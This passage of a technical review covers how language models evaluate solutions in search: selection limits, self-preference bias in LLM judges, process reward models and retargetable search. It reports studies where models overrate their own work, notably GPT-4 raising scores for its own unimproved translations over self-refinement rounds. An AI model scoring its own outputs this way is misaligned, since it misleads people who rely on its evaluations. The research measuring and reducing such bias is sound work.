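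That was still good enough to help choose among solutions from much stronger models. GPT-5.5 solved 83.1% of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks in one attempt. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among five attempts and raised this to 86.5%, while perfect selection would have reached 92.1%. It therefore gained 3.4 of the 9 available points, or about three tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, the candidates came from three models that averaged 76.1%. Selection raised this to 78.2%, only 1.4 points above the best of the three models, while perfect selection would have reached 84.4%.

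In these two tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged other models' work, so they don't measure self-evaluation. Buvanesh and colleagues tried the method with GPT-OSS-20B as both proposer and evaluator. On HMMT, the method's best accuracy was 8 points below SCORPIO's. On LiveCodeBench, SCORPIO reached the same accuracy at two thirds of the cost. However, they used only one criterion, so the method couldn't benefit from splitting the question.

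### Where selection stops improving

Additional rounds of scoring eventually stop improving the ranking. With SCORPIO, doubling the number of rounds from 10 to 20 reduced the variance by 19% to 28% but changed the squared bias by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error across the tests. Buvanesh and colleagues extrapolated the variance curve to an unlimited number of rounds and estimated that bias would then account for 91% to 99% of the error.

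As a result, selection accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 percentage points below pass@128, across two models and three benchmarks.

Drawing more samples can widen the gap between selection accuracy and pass@N. When GPT-OSS-20B used V1 on LiveCodeBench, the gap grew from about 5 points with 8 solutions to 11 points with 128. A larger sample is more likely to include a correct solution, but it also contains more wrong ones, and selection fails if even one of them scores higher than every correct one.

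Larger models also have this problem. Buvanesh and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, make eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and judge them with SCORPIO. Accuracy levelled off about 9 points below pass@8, and again the variance kept falling while the bias did not. The model compared summaries of its attempts instead of the full records, so details missing from the summaries may explain some of the gap.

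Training can improve a model's judgement of its own work. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B both to solve programming problems and to rate pairs of its own solutions. They rewarded a rating only if it was close to the truth, because otherwise the model learned to give every solution a safe middle score. Choosing among 16 solutions, the model solved 53.9% of the problems in one version of LiveCodeBench, compared with 47.4% for a model trained in the same way to rate solutions one at a time. The training also improved single attempts by 3 to 9 points more than ordinary reinforcement learning did on three programming tests.

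### Using a different model as the judge

Another way to reduce the bias is to have a different model score the solutions. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that as models become stronger, they get worse at verifying their own solutions and better at verifying those from other model families. One reason is that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning.

Buvanesh and colleagues had several models judge solutions written by Qwen3.5 4B. Using GPT-OSS-20B as the judge instead of Qwen3.5 4B reduced the ranking error on HMMT from 17% to 7% and raised the accuracy of the selected solutions from 67.6% to 75.0%. On LiveCodeBench, the error fell from 23% to 13% and accuracy rose from 57.0% to 71.6%. Much of this gain may come from GPT-OSS-20B being more capable, since a larger Qwen model also judged the solutions better than Qwen3.5 4B did.

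Two models can judge solutions with similar accuracy but make different mistakes. On LiveCodeBench, Google's small Gemma 4 model had almost the same bias as Qwen3.5 4B, but the two disagreed on 13.9% of the pairs. Only Gemma was right on 7.7% of all pairs, and only Qwen was right on 6.2%. Combining their scores might therefore correct some errors that neither model could remove by rescoring the solutions.

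## Self-preference bias and what it does inside a search

If a model consistently ranks a wrong solution above a right one, scoring them again won't help. One suspected cause is self-preference bias, a model's tendency to score its own output higher than its quality warrants. Most of the evidence for this bias comes from models that compare their own text with another model's. In a search with a single model, every candidate is the model's own, which limits how the bias can affect the search.

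### Separating bias from a justified preference

A model that always votes for its own answer may simply write better answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate the two explanations by treating the score of a model's own answer as its quality plus a bias:

```
P(evaluator prefers its own answer) = σ(quality gap + bias)
```

The quality gap is the quality of the evaluator's own answer minus that of the other answer. The logistic function, σ, converts a difference in scores into a probability. An unbiased evaluator picks its own answer 27% of the time when that answer is worse by 1 unit. With a bias of 1, this rises to 50%.

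Measuring the bias therefore requires an outside verdict on quality. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's. Three models from other families then decided by majority vote which summary was better. This sorts Llama's votes into three groups:

| Llama votes for | Outside models prefer | Classification |
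|---|---|---|
| Its own summary | GPT-3.5's summary | Unjustified self-preference |
| Its own summary | Llama's summary | Justified self-preference |
| GPT-3.5's summary | GPT-3.5's summary | Unbiased agreement |

A simpler measure is the average probability that the model votes for its own text minus the average probability that it votes for the other text, but this mixes justified and unjustified votes. The classification is more informative, but it depends on the outside models being right. Barzdukas and colleagues checked 283 of those models' verdicts by hand.

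### Recognition and familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 identified its own news summary 73.5% of the time when it was paired with one by a person or another model. Fine-tuning on 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%. The fine-tuned versions' preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with their ability to recognise them. Versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship.

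Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. They also swapped the author labels on the summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary falsely labelled as their own on one of the two sets of articles, but the swap had no clear effect on the other set.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports a similar effect of labels in a word-association task. GPT-4o paired positive words with "GPT" when the prompt correctly identified it as ChatGPT, and with "Gemini" when the prompt called it Gemini. The task tested associations with names rather than the scoring of text, but the result is a reason to leave authorship out of an evaluator's prompt.

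Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that familiarity causes self-preference bias. They compared the votes of eight models with human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. They measured bias as the difference between these two rates, and GPT-4's, at 52 percentage points, was the largest of the eight.

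Wataoka and colleagues measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. For example, if every token has a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. Four of the six open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did. When perplexity was similar, these four favoured their own answers about as much as other models' answers. This suggests they favoured text they might have written, whether or not they had written it. The researchers could not get perplexities for GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias.

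### How much bias remains after better controls

An evaluator may also vote for its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) controls for this by replacing the evaluator's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. It counts as bias only the extra probability the evaluator gives its own answer. The table shows some of the paper's results, with the fourth column calculated from the other two.

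| Evaluator | Test | Vote for its own inferior answer | Vote for another model's inferior answer | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | AlpacaEval, general instructions | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | AlpacaEval, general instructions | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MATH-500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU exam questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
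| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

This control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference across their experiments. Larger models tended to have more of the remaining 10.4%. Individual figures can be uncertain. For example, the one for Qwen2.5 72B on MATH-500 comes from only 20 problems.

The control also explains conflicting results about model size. Chen and colleagues found that self-preference fell from 41.7 points in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 2.1 points in the 14-billion-parameter version. Roytburg and colleagues reused their data and found that the smallest model's votes were almost random. It usually wrote the worse answer, so random voting gave it far more wins than the quality of its answers justified. Once they allowed for this, the 14-billion-parameter model had the larger bias, at 9.2 points.

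The GPT-4 result casts doubt on the earlier evidence from news summaries, but it also has a weakness. The replacement summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, so they may have been better than GPT-4's even if both lost to the same competitor.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found bias even when they asked models yes-or-no questions with objective answers, such as whether a program passes a particular unit test. Using only tests that the programs had failed, they divided the rate at which an evaluator wrongly passed its own programs by the rate at which it wrongly passed unrelated models' programs. A ratio of 1 means no bias.

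On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0% of its own failures and 1.9% of the other failures, a ratio of 20. Part of the reason is that GPT-5's mistakes are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how hard they were to judge, the ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. In the easiest group, GPT-5 passed none of its own failures.

They then tested the familiarity explanation on nine open models. Among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity for each evaluator, the ratio was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, 1.03 on medical conversations and 0.94 on a test of following instructions. Familiarity therefore doesn't seem to explain all the bias on programming. However, that quarter is broad enough that an evaluator's own programs may still have had lower perplexity than the others in it.

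This result is compatible with the finding that 89.6% of measured self-preference comes from uncertainty. Roytburg and colleagues count the votes for an evaluator's own inferior answers and subtract the votes that another model's inferior answer would also have received. Pombal and colleagues divide by the errors on other models' failures, so their ratio already allows for much of the same uncertainty. In the table, Qwen2.5 72B gave its own inferior answers a 54.1% chance and others' a 34.1% chance. Subtracting the second figure removes 63% of the first, yet the ratio between the two is 1.59. By the same arithmetic, removing 89.6% leaves a ratio of about 1.12. The two studies also used different models and tasks, and Roytburg and colleagues' average includes many evaluators with no bias.

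Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, also found that familiarity explains only part of the preference. They had models from four families judge pairs of answers, with no model judging its own text. An answer received 6.7 percentage points more support from an evaluator in its own family than from evaluators in other families. Evaluators gave the typical token a probability of about 50% in same-family text, compared with 25% in other text. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. This doesn't show that familiarity caused 61% of the effect, since something else could make a text both more predictable and more highly rated.

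### What mitigation achieves

Barzdukas and colleagues tried to remove the bias with steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations as it runs. They built one vector by averaging the difference between the activations for unbiased and biased votes, and another by numerical optimisation. They hid who wrote each summary while building the vectors. The table shows the share of votes that changed. A perfect method would change all the unjustified votes and none of the others.

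| Method | Unjustified self-preference | Justified self-preference | Unbiased agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on preferred votes | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Steering, averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering, optimised vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Always voting for the other summary | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The averaged vector's results are close to those in the last row, which were calculated for comparison, so the vector seems mainly to have made Llama vote against itself. Fine-tuning corrected only half of the biased votes but did much less damage. A prompt reminding Llama about the bias corrected none of them.

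Removing differences in style can reduce self-preference bias. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same lively style, the bias of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. More reasoning reduces the bias less reliably. Roytburg and colleagues found that a written chain of thought reduced it in some models and increased it in others. Pombal and colleagues saw no reduction when they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

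### When every candidate is the model's own

Most of these studies compared text from different models, so applying their findings to a search requires some inference. If the evaluator adds the same bonus to everything the model writes, the bonus cancels whenever the code only ranks candidates. Breadth-first search keeps the same states, and Monte Carlo tree search visits the same branches. Pombal and colleagues found stronger self-preference in pairwise comparisons than in separate yes-or-no judgements, but this is not necessarily a reason to avoid pairwise ranking of one model's own solutions, since both solutions get the bonus.

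A uniform bonus does affect fixed thresholds. If depth-first search abandons states rated below 6, a bonus of 1 keeps a dead end that deserves 5.5, and the search uses model calls to explore the states below it. If the search stops at the first answer rated 9 or more, the same bonus lets a wrong answer that deserves 8.5 end it. A bonus can also hide differences at the top of a scale. If the maximum is 10, a bonus of 2 gives solutions that deserve 8, 9 and 10 the same score. Models can also be too harsh on their own work. GPT-4 rejected nearly all of its own correct graph colourings, and an evaluator that does this can prune the right branch.

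A bonus for familiar text doesn't cancel out when a model compares its own steps, because some are more familiar to it than others. In a made-up example, a step's score is its quality plus c times the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it.

| Step | Model's probability | Quality | Quality plus 1 | Score with c = 0.5 | Score with c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 6 | 7 | **5.65** | **4.96** |
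| B | 20% | 7 | 8 | **6.20** | **4.59** |
| C | 2% | 8 | 9 | **6.04** | **2.13** |

Step C is the best of the three, and the search still picks it when every step gets an extra point. The search picks B when c = 0.5 and A when c = 1.5. A is the worst step and the one the model would most often have written without a search.

The effect resembles lowering the sampling temperature. Suppose the proposer draws many candidates, and the code picks one with probability proportional to exp(score/τ), as in stochastic beam search. If p is the model's probability for a step, its chance of being picked is then proportional to

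```
p × exp((quality + c × ln p)/τ)  =  p^(1 + c/τ) × exp(quality/τ)
```

When c equals τ, the bias in effect squares the model's probabilities, as a temperature of 0.5 does for single tokens. The beam search by Xie and colleagues already deliberately includes the proposer's probability in its score. If its correctness prompt also favours familiar text, the search counts that probability twice.

Giving some weight to a step's probability can help, because likely steps are often right. In Blocksworld, step probability guided the RAP search much better than self-evaluation did. The weight does the most harm when a solution requires a step that the model rarely writes, which is also when search is most needed.

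The size of c is uncertain. In Awuni and colleagues' study, making an answer more familiar by one standard deviation would raise the chance of the evaluator choosing it from 50% to about 54%. This effect is small in one comparison, but it can recur at every depth of a search. It may also be larger for single steps than for whole solutions, because the study measured familiarity by the average probability per token. One unusual step in a ten-step solution changes that average only a tenth as much as it would if the evaluator rated the step alone.

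Models could also give a larger bonus to outputs they recognise as their own. Pombal and colleagues asked each open model in their study which outputs it had written. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio of false passes was 1.88 for programs that the models recognised as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. A search might therefore favour branches written in the model's most recognisable style.

### A test in self-refinement

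Self-refinement is a simple search in which one model criticises its answer, rewrites it and scores the new version, which the code keeps only if it scores higher than the old one. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2024) ran ten rounds of this with six models and compared the models' scores with outside measures of quality.

For translations from Yoruba into English, a human rater scored 50 outputs from before the first round and 50 from after the last, on a 25-point scale. GPT-4's scores for its own translations were 8.1 points too high at the start and 14.6 points too high at the end, while the human scores showed no measurable improvement. In one example, GPT-4 changed a few words of a mistranslated sentence about diabetic mice and raised the score it gave the sentence from −11 to 0, a perfect score, while the human score stayed at −11.

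If GPT-4 had given all its translations the same bonus, the gap would have stayed at 8.1 points. But the growth doesn't have to come from a preference for familiar text, because a rule that accepts only higher scores also selects versions that the model overrated by chance. The result shows that overrating can build up when a single model writes and accepts every revision. On another task, writing text that included about 30 given concepts, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did improve for about five rounds before levelling off.

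### When a second model helps

A second model can correct the ranking if different text is familiar to it. Suppose this model gives steps A, B and C in the example probabilities of 40%, 25% and 15%. With c = 0.5, their scores are 5.54, 6.31 and 7.05, so the search picks C. If the second model also gives C only 2%, C's score stays at 6.04 and the search picks B again. A different evaluator helps only if it doesn't share the proposer's blind spots and judges the task well enough.

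A model from the same family is a poor choice for scoring partial solutions. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-oss-120B accepted incorrect solutions from GPT-5 about nine times as often as incorrect solutions from unrelated models, though this is partly because GPT-5's mistakes were subtler. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared evaluators with human judgements in seven languages and found that evaluators favoured their own family in nine of 12 related pairs of models.

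If several models propose steps and one of them also evaluates, self-preference bias leads the evaluator to favor its own steps over the other models' steps. The search may then spend too much of its budget on the evaluator's branches. An evaluator unrelated to any of the proposers avoids this particular problem.

Combining several evaluators can dilute the bias of each one. When Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five models from different families, the ratio for GPT-5's programs fell from 20 to 4.2. The vote could not remove errors that the models shared. On tests that every program had failed, where any verdict of "passed" is a mistake, the evaluators' agreement was 0.15 on LiveCodeBench and 0.31 on the instruction-following test. Independent mistakes would give an agreement of about 0, the level expected by chance, and perfect agreement would give 1.

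Adding weaker evaluators can also make the result worse. In the study by Mikhailov and colleagues, the best single model agreed with people on 68.8% of the judgements. A majority vote of the top five models agreed on 68.2%, and a vote of all 12 on 63.7%.

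## Prompted self-evaluation compared with trained process reward models

A search can prompt a general model to rate partial solutions, or it can use a process reward model, which takes a problem and the steps so far and gives each step a score. A process reward model is trained on solutions with labelled steps, so the meaning of its scores depends on where the labels came from.

### Labels from people

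In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label each step of competition mathematics solutions written by a version of GPT-4 as positive, negative or neutral. The neutral label was for steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

Because labelling was expensive, the researchers chose solutions to teach the reward model as much as possible. They favoured solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, since it had to be mistaken about at least one step. In a smaller experiment, where a large reward model supplied the labels instead of people, this method needed about 2.6 times less data than random selection.

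During training, the model predicts the label for each step as a single token after that step. To score a whole solution, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct, so a solution with steps at 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6 scores 0.51. One pass through the model scores every step, so this kind of evaluator uses much less compute than a judge that writes out its reasoning.

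When the reward model chose among 1,860 solutions per problem, it solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. It clearly beat both a majority vote and an outcome reward model, which is trained only on whether complete solutions are right. On 234 questions from new mathematics, physics and chemistry exams, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for the vote.

### Labels from sampled continuations

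Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with sampling. They defined a good step as one from which a model can reach the right answer, and labelled each step as follows:

1. Take the solution up to and including the step.
2. Have a language model finish it eight times.
3. Compare the eight final answers with the answer key.
4. Record a hard label, which is 1 if any answer is right and 0 otherwise, or a soft label, which is the share of right answers.

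If three of the eight continuations succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 3/8, or 0.375. Eight samples give only a rough estimate. With three successes, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 9% to 76%.

Even an exact success rate would not show whether a step is correct. In the puzzle with 4, 9, 10 and 13, the equation 4 + 9 = 13 is correct arithmetic, but its value is zero because it leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24. The equation 13 − 9 = 4 can lead to a solution, but a model that finishes the puzzle from there only one time in ten will fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. The step then gets a hard label of 0, although using a stronger model might have resulted in a 1. A wrong step can also get a 1 if a single continuation corrects the mistake or reaches the right answer by luck.

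Value can still be more useful to a search than correctness, but the labels measure the success of the model that wrote the continuations. If the search uses a different proposer, the scores may be too high or too low. This may partly explain why some reward models trained on other models' solutions misled the search in the study by Liu and colleagues.

When the *Math-Shepherd* reward model was used to choose among 256 solutions per problem from Llama 2 70B, 44.5% of MATH-500 problems were solved, compared with 39.4% for a majority vote. Training the reward model required an answer key but no human judgement of individual steps. The newer *LeanPRM* (2026) uses step labels grounded in the proof checker Lean to train a scorer that reads only ordinary mathematical prose.

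### What estimated labels get wrong

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared three sources of labels using the same 7-billion-parameter base model. One test was ProcessBench, where an evaluator must find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones, so an evaluator that approves every solution scores zero.

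| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | ProcessBench score | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight continuations per step | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, prompted as a judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The human labels were best for finding mistakes, despite being fewer. The order reversed on best-of-8, where none of the three beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. The best-of-8 differences are small and could be noise, but Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation. Models often reach a right answer through faulty steps, especially on hard problems. Best-of-8 counts those solutions as successes, so overlooking the faulty steps doesn't lower a scorer's result.

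The estimated labels worked well on the school problems of GSM8K, where they gave a higher ProcessBench score than the human labels, but badly on the olympiad-level problems of Omni-MATH. On Omni-MATH, the scorer trained on estimated labels reported a mistake in 46% of the solutions that had none, compared with about 14% for the scorer trained on human labels. We would expect this if many correct steps on hard problems had been labelled as incorrect because all eight continuations failed.

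Estimated labels also change how the scores should be combined. Suppose a solution has three steps with values of 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. Multiplying them gives 0.28, but the low early scores only reflect the chance of a later mistake, and by the last step no mistake has occurred. Zhang and colleagues found that scorers trained on estimated labels chose solutions better using only the last score, while multiplying the scores or taking the lowest worked better with the other two kinds of label. Cinquin and colleagues compared scores at different depths and found that early ones are also less reliable.

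To clean up the labels, Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which the continuations and the prompted judge gave the same location for the first error. This filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions, and a reward model trained on them matched the ProcessBench score of one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. They then trained their final reward models on a larger filtered dataset and compared them with prompted general models.

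| Evaluator | How it judges | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Prompted | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 61.9 |
| QwQ 32B, a reasoning model | Prompted | 71.5 |
| Final 7B reward model | Trained | 73.5 |
| Final 72B reward model | Trained | 78.3 |
| o1-mini, a reasoning model | Prompted | 87.9 |

The trained 7B model beat Qwen2.5 72B, which had helped filter its labels. But o1-mini, a 2024 model with no special training as a scorer, beat both reward models by a wide margin. The ability to work through a solution seems to matter at least as much as training on step labels. General models have improved a lot since then, so a strong prompted judge today would probably also beat these reward models at finding mistakes, though it would use more compute per step.

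### Training a judge to reason first

A scorer can also learn to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built one called ThinkPRM in *Process Reward Models That Think*. They prompted QwQ 32B to check solutions from PRM800K step by step and kept 1,000 written checks in which every verdict matched the human label. They then fine-tuned other reasoning models on these checks.

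ThinkPRM's 1,000 training checks contained about 8,000 step labels. Khalifa and colleagues trained a classifier, which outputs scores without reasoning, on 712,000 labels. In a beam search on MATH-500 problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM still beat a classifier built from the same base model by about 5 percentage points. It also beat that base model prompted as a judge. A version of ThinkPRM trained on 128,000 checks filtered only by their verdict on the final answer did much worse than one trained on 65,000 checks whose step verdicts matched the human labels.

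The trained models did better than the prompted judges partly because training fixed basic failures. Without training, the models sometimes went into loops, tried to solve the problem themselves or ended without a usable verdict. Changing a few words in the instructions could also shift their ProcessBench score by 3 to 4 points.

A trained process reward model that reasons before scoring can still generate many tokens. ThinkPRM's checks typically used between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens each, so a search that requested a separate check for each of 80 candidate steps would generate between 80,000 and 400,000 tokens of evaluation.

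Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, used reinforcement learning instead of worked examples. Their method has three stages:

1. Teach the proposer to divide its solutions into coherent chunks, so that an equation stays with the sentence that explains it.
2. Estimate the success rate before and after each chunk from 16 continuations, and label the chunk as good or bad.
3. Have the judge reason about each chunk and give a verdict, and reward it when the verdict matches the label.

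Some labelling rules for process reward models take progress into account. If a chunk of a solution lowers the chance of success from 60% to 30%, it would still get a good label under a rule that only requires one continuation to succeed. One alternative divides the new success rate by the old one and labels the chunk bad if the ratio is no higher than a threshold, such as 0.8. Here the ratio is 0.5, so the chunk gets a bad label.

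With the best labelling rule, the 7-billion-parameter judge scored 61.9 on ProcessBench, while an ordinary classifier trained on the same kind of labels scored 39.7. Much of the gain came from the reasoning. With the ratio rule, the full method scored 60.5, while a version trained with reinforcement learning to give verdicts without reasoning scored 47.9. Zhang and colleagues' final model of the same size scored higher than either, but it was built on a model specialised for mathematics and trained on filtered labels.

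Xiong and colleagues also used the judge in a simple search. The judge accepts each chunk or has the proposer rewrite it, up to five times. This raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 73.3% to 79.0%, compared with 76.7% when a classifier made the decisions. For every 650 tokens the judge accepted, it rejected about 300, and its own reasoning used additional tokens. The 73.3% is the average for single attempts, so the result doesn't show whether using the same computation for repeated sampling would have raised accuracy more.

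### Learning values from the search itself

All of these methods need human labels or an answer key. Mendes and Ritter trained an evaluator without either in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (2025). A state is often easier to judge after looking one step ahead, and their method, self-taught lookahead, relies on this.

Suppose the evaluator scores the numbers 4, 4 and 10 at 3 out of 10. The search tries several next steps, and the evaluator scores one of the results, 4 and 6, at 9. The code then uses that 9, possibly with a small discount, as the new target for 4, 4 and 10. It fine-tunes the evaluator to write down the best next step, the resulting state and the reason for that state's score, and then to give the new value. After training, the evaluator can predict the next step itself when it scores a state, without the search taking that step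 first.

The main test was WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to buy an item that fits a description. Mendes and Ritter trained Llama 3.1 8B as an evaluator on about 1,500 examples from 50 tasks. With GPT-3.5 proposing the actions, success on 500 new tasks rose from 26.4% with the untrained evaluator to 36.6% with the trained one. Using GPT-4o as the evaluator raised success to 40.6% but cost about ten times as much. With GPT-4o proposing the actions, success was 40.6% with the trained Llama evaluator and 40.8% with GPT-4o as the evaluator. The agent had three attempts at each task in all these tests.

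The new information comes from the state each action leads to. The evaluator gets no feedback on whether a purchase was right, so if it misjudges finished states, the lookahead carries that error back to earlier ones. A system trained with real rewards did better, at 50.5%. In the Game of 24, success on unfamiliar puzzles fell at first and improved only after further rounds of training.

### Prompted and trained evaluators in the same search

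Buvanesh and colleagues used prompted group scoring to prune partial solutions and compared it with ThinkPRM, a trained scorer with 1.5 billion parameters, and DeepConf, which relies on the proposer's token probabilities. With either group scoring or ThinkPRM, the code dropped a quarter of the unfinished solutions up to four times, so a search that started with 128 would keep 41 after four rounds if none finished early.

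On LiveCodeBench, group scoring led by 10 points with GPT-OSS-20B and by 12 points with Qwen3.5 4B. On the 2024 AIME, it was about as accurate as DeepConf with both models, and it was 6 points ahead of ThinkPRM with Qwen3.5 4B.

Buvanesh and colleagues attribute ThinkPRM's weakness on code mainly to its mathematical training data. Khalifa and colleagues report that ThinkPRM transferred well to programming, but they compared it with a classifier, which it beat by 4.5 points on a subset of LiveCodeBench. The two findings are compatible, because a scorer can transfer better than a classifier and still do worse than a larger prompted model.

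The mathematical training data can't be the whole explanation, because ThinkPRM also trailed on the AIME, though only by 6 points, or about two problems. The prompted judges were much larger than ThinkPRM, with 4 and 20 billion parameters, and they compared solutions in groups while ThinkPRM scored each one separately. Buvanesh and colleagues also used ThinkPRM differently from its designers, who had it check much shorter steps in a beam search. The methods also chose their final answers differently, so part of the lead may come from better selection at the end rather than better pruning.

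The result is still useful to someone building a wrapper, because the model that proposes the steps can also score them without being trained as an evaluator. Training an evaluator can still help, though. Khalifa and colleagues compared trained and prompted evaluators that started from the same base model, and the trained one was better.

### Goals held in weights or in text

A mathematical process reward model receives the problem as text, but the standard it applies is in its weights. Its input doesn't specify whether to look for a correct proof, a short one or one that a beginner could follow. Someone who wants short proofs has to collect new labels and train the model again.

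Producing new labels can take a lot of computation, even when only the subject changes. *Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning via Reward-Guided Dual-Phase Search* (2025) describes a search with separate reward models for plans and their execution. For mathematics, it used about 800,000 training samples, with five continuations for each step that needed a label. For programming, the researchers built another dataset from about 3,600 examples. In the *STEPWISER* study, labelling with the 7-billion-parameter model took about 14 days on eight GPUs. The survey by Wei and colleagues notes that automated labelling is still confined to narrow domains such as mathematics.

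A prompted judge is much easier to change than a trained process reward model. To move from mathematics to logic puzzles, Buvanesh and colleagues only replaced the phrase "expert math contest grader" in the prompt for finished solutions. They also used prompts to set different standards for different tasks, telling the model to grade only the final answer in mathematics, not the quality of the method, and to prefer the more robust program in programming if several seemed correct.

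Judges that score against a written rubric are an intermediate case. *Grad2Reward* (2026) gives the usual formula:

```
reward = w × (1 if the judge says the output meets criterion c, otherwise 0)
```

Suppose a rubric gives 3 points to a program that handles every input and 1 point to a program that uses no outside libraries. If program A meets only the first criterion and program B only the second, A wins 3 to 1. Raising the second weight to 5 makes B win 5 to 3. This change is certain to have the intended effect because code adds up the points after the judge gives its verdicts. Rewriting a criterion is less predictable because the result depends on how the judge interprets the new wording.

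A rubric can also describe both ends of the scale. The judge in *ARBOR* (2026) compares two attempts using descriptions of a high-scoring and a low-scoring response. Some reward models write the rubric themselves. RM-R1, described in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), does so before it scores an answer. People can read such a rubric, but the model's weights determine its content.

| Evaluator | What a new goal requires | Accuracy | Outside its training domain |
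|---|---|---|---|
| Trained scorer | New labels and more training | Can beat a prompted judge built on the same model | Often weaker, especially if it doesn't reason |
| Judge with a rubric | New criteria or weights | Varies with how clear each criterion is | Needs criteria that suit the new domain |
| Prompted judge | A new prompt | High for strong reasoning models | One prompt worked for both mathematics and code |

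A program can also encode the goal. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) checks individual steps against rules derived from the input and output types that each operation allows. No model has to interpret these rules, but they cover only properties that code can test.

How a judge model applies a written goal still depends on its weights. *PRO-Step* (2026) trained a scorer for systems that look up information before answering, using labels that QwQ 32B produced from written criteria. The researchers compared these labels with a frontier model's judgements, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.82 on whether an answer was correct, but only 0.12 on whether a reasoning step provided "new useful information". Rewriting a prompt to ask for useful steps could therefore lead two judges to favour quite different steps.

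A judge may also fail to apply a standard it seems to understand. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) uses different prompts to score a programming agent as it diagnoses a problem, edits the code and verifies the fix. The judge sometimes scored agents too highly when they were repeating themselves, so the researchers combined its score with a simple rule-based one.

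A trained judge's prompt can describe a different goal from the one it was trained on. *STEPWISER* prompts its judge to check whether a chunk contains any explicit errors, but trains it to predict labels based on the success of later continuations. These goals can differ because a chunk without errors may still not lead to a solution. If the judge has learned to predict success, its prompt does not exactly describe what it does, and editing that prompt may have less effect than the wording suggests.

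## What it means for a search to be retargetable

An evaluator's prompt is easy to rewrite, but the search may then work less well for the new goal than it did for the old one. johnswentworth defines a general-purpose search as one that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. We can test a search against this definition by judging the consequences of its plan by the goal we supplied.

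### Planning for any goal in a wide class

A route-finding program is retargetable because it accepts any start and destination on its map. It is also recursive because it can plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle by first using the same method to find a route to Sacramento. Recursion requires a search whose goal is easy to replace, so johnswentworth expects training to favour retargetable searches over ones with a single built-in goal.

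The definition covers only planning, not gathering information, building a model of the world, carrying out the plan or noticing when the plan needs to change. A general-purpose search also doesn't have to solve every problem someone can state briefly, since that would be NP-hard.

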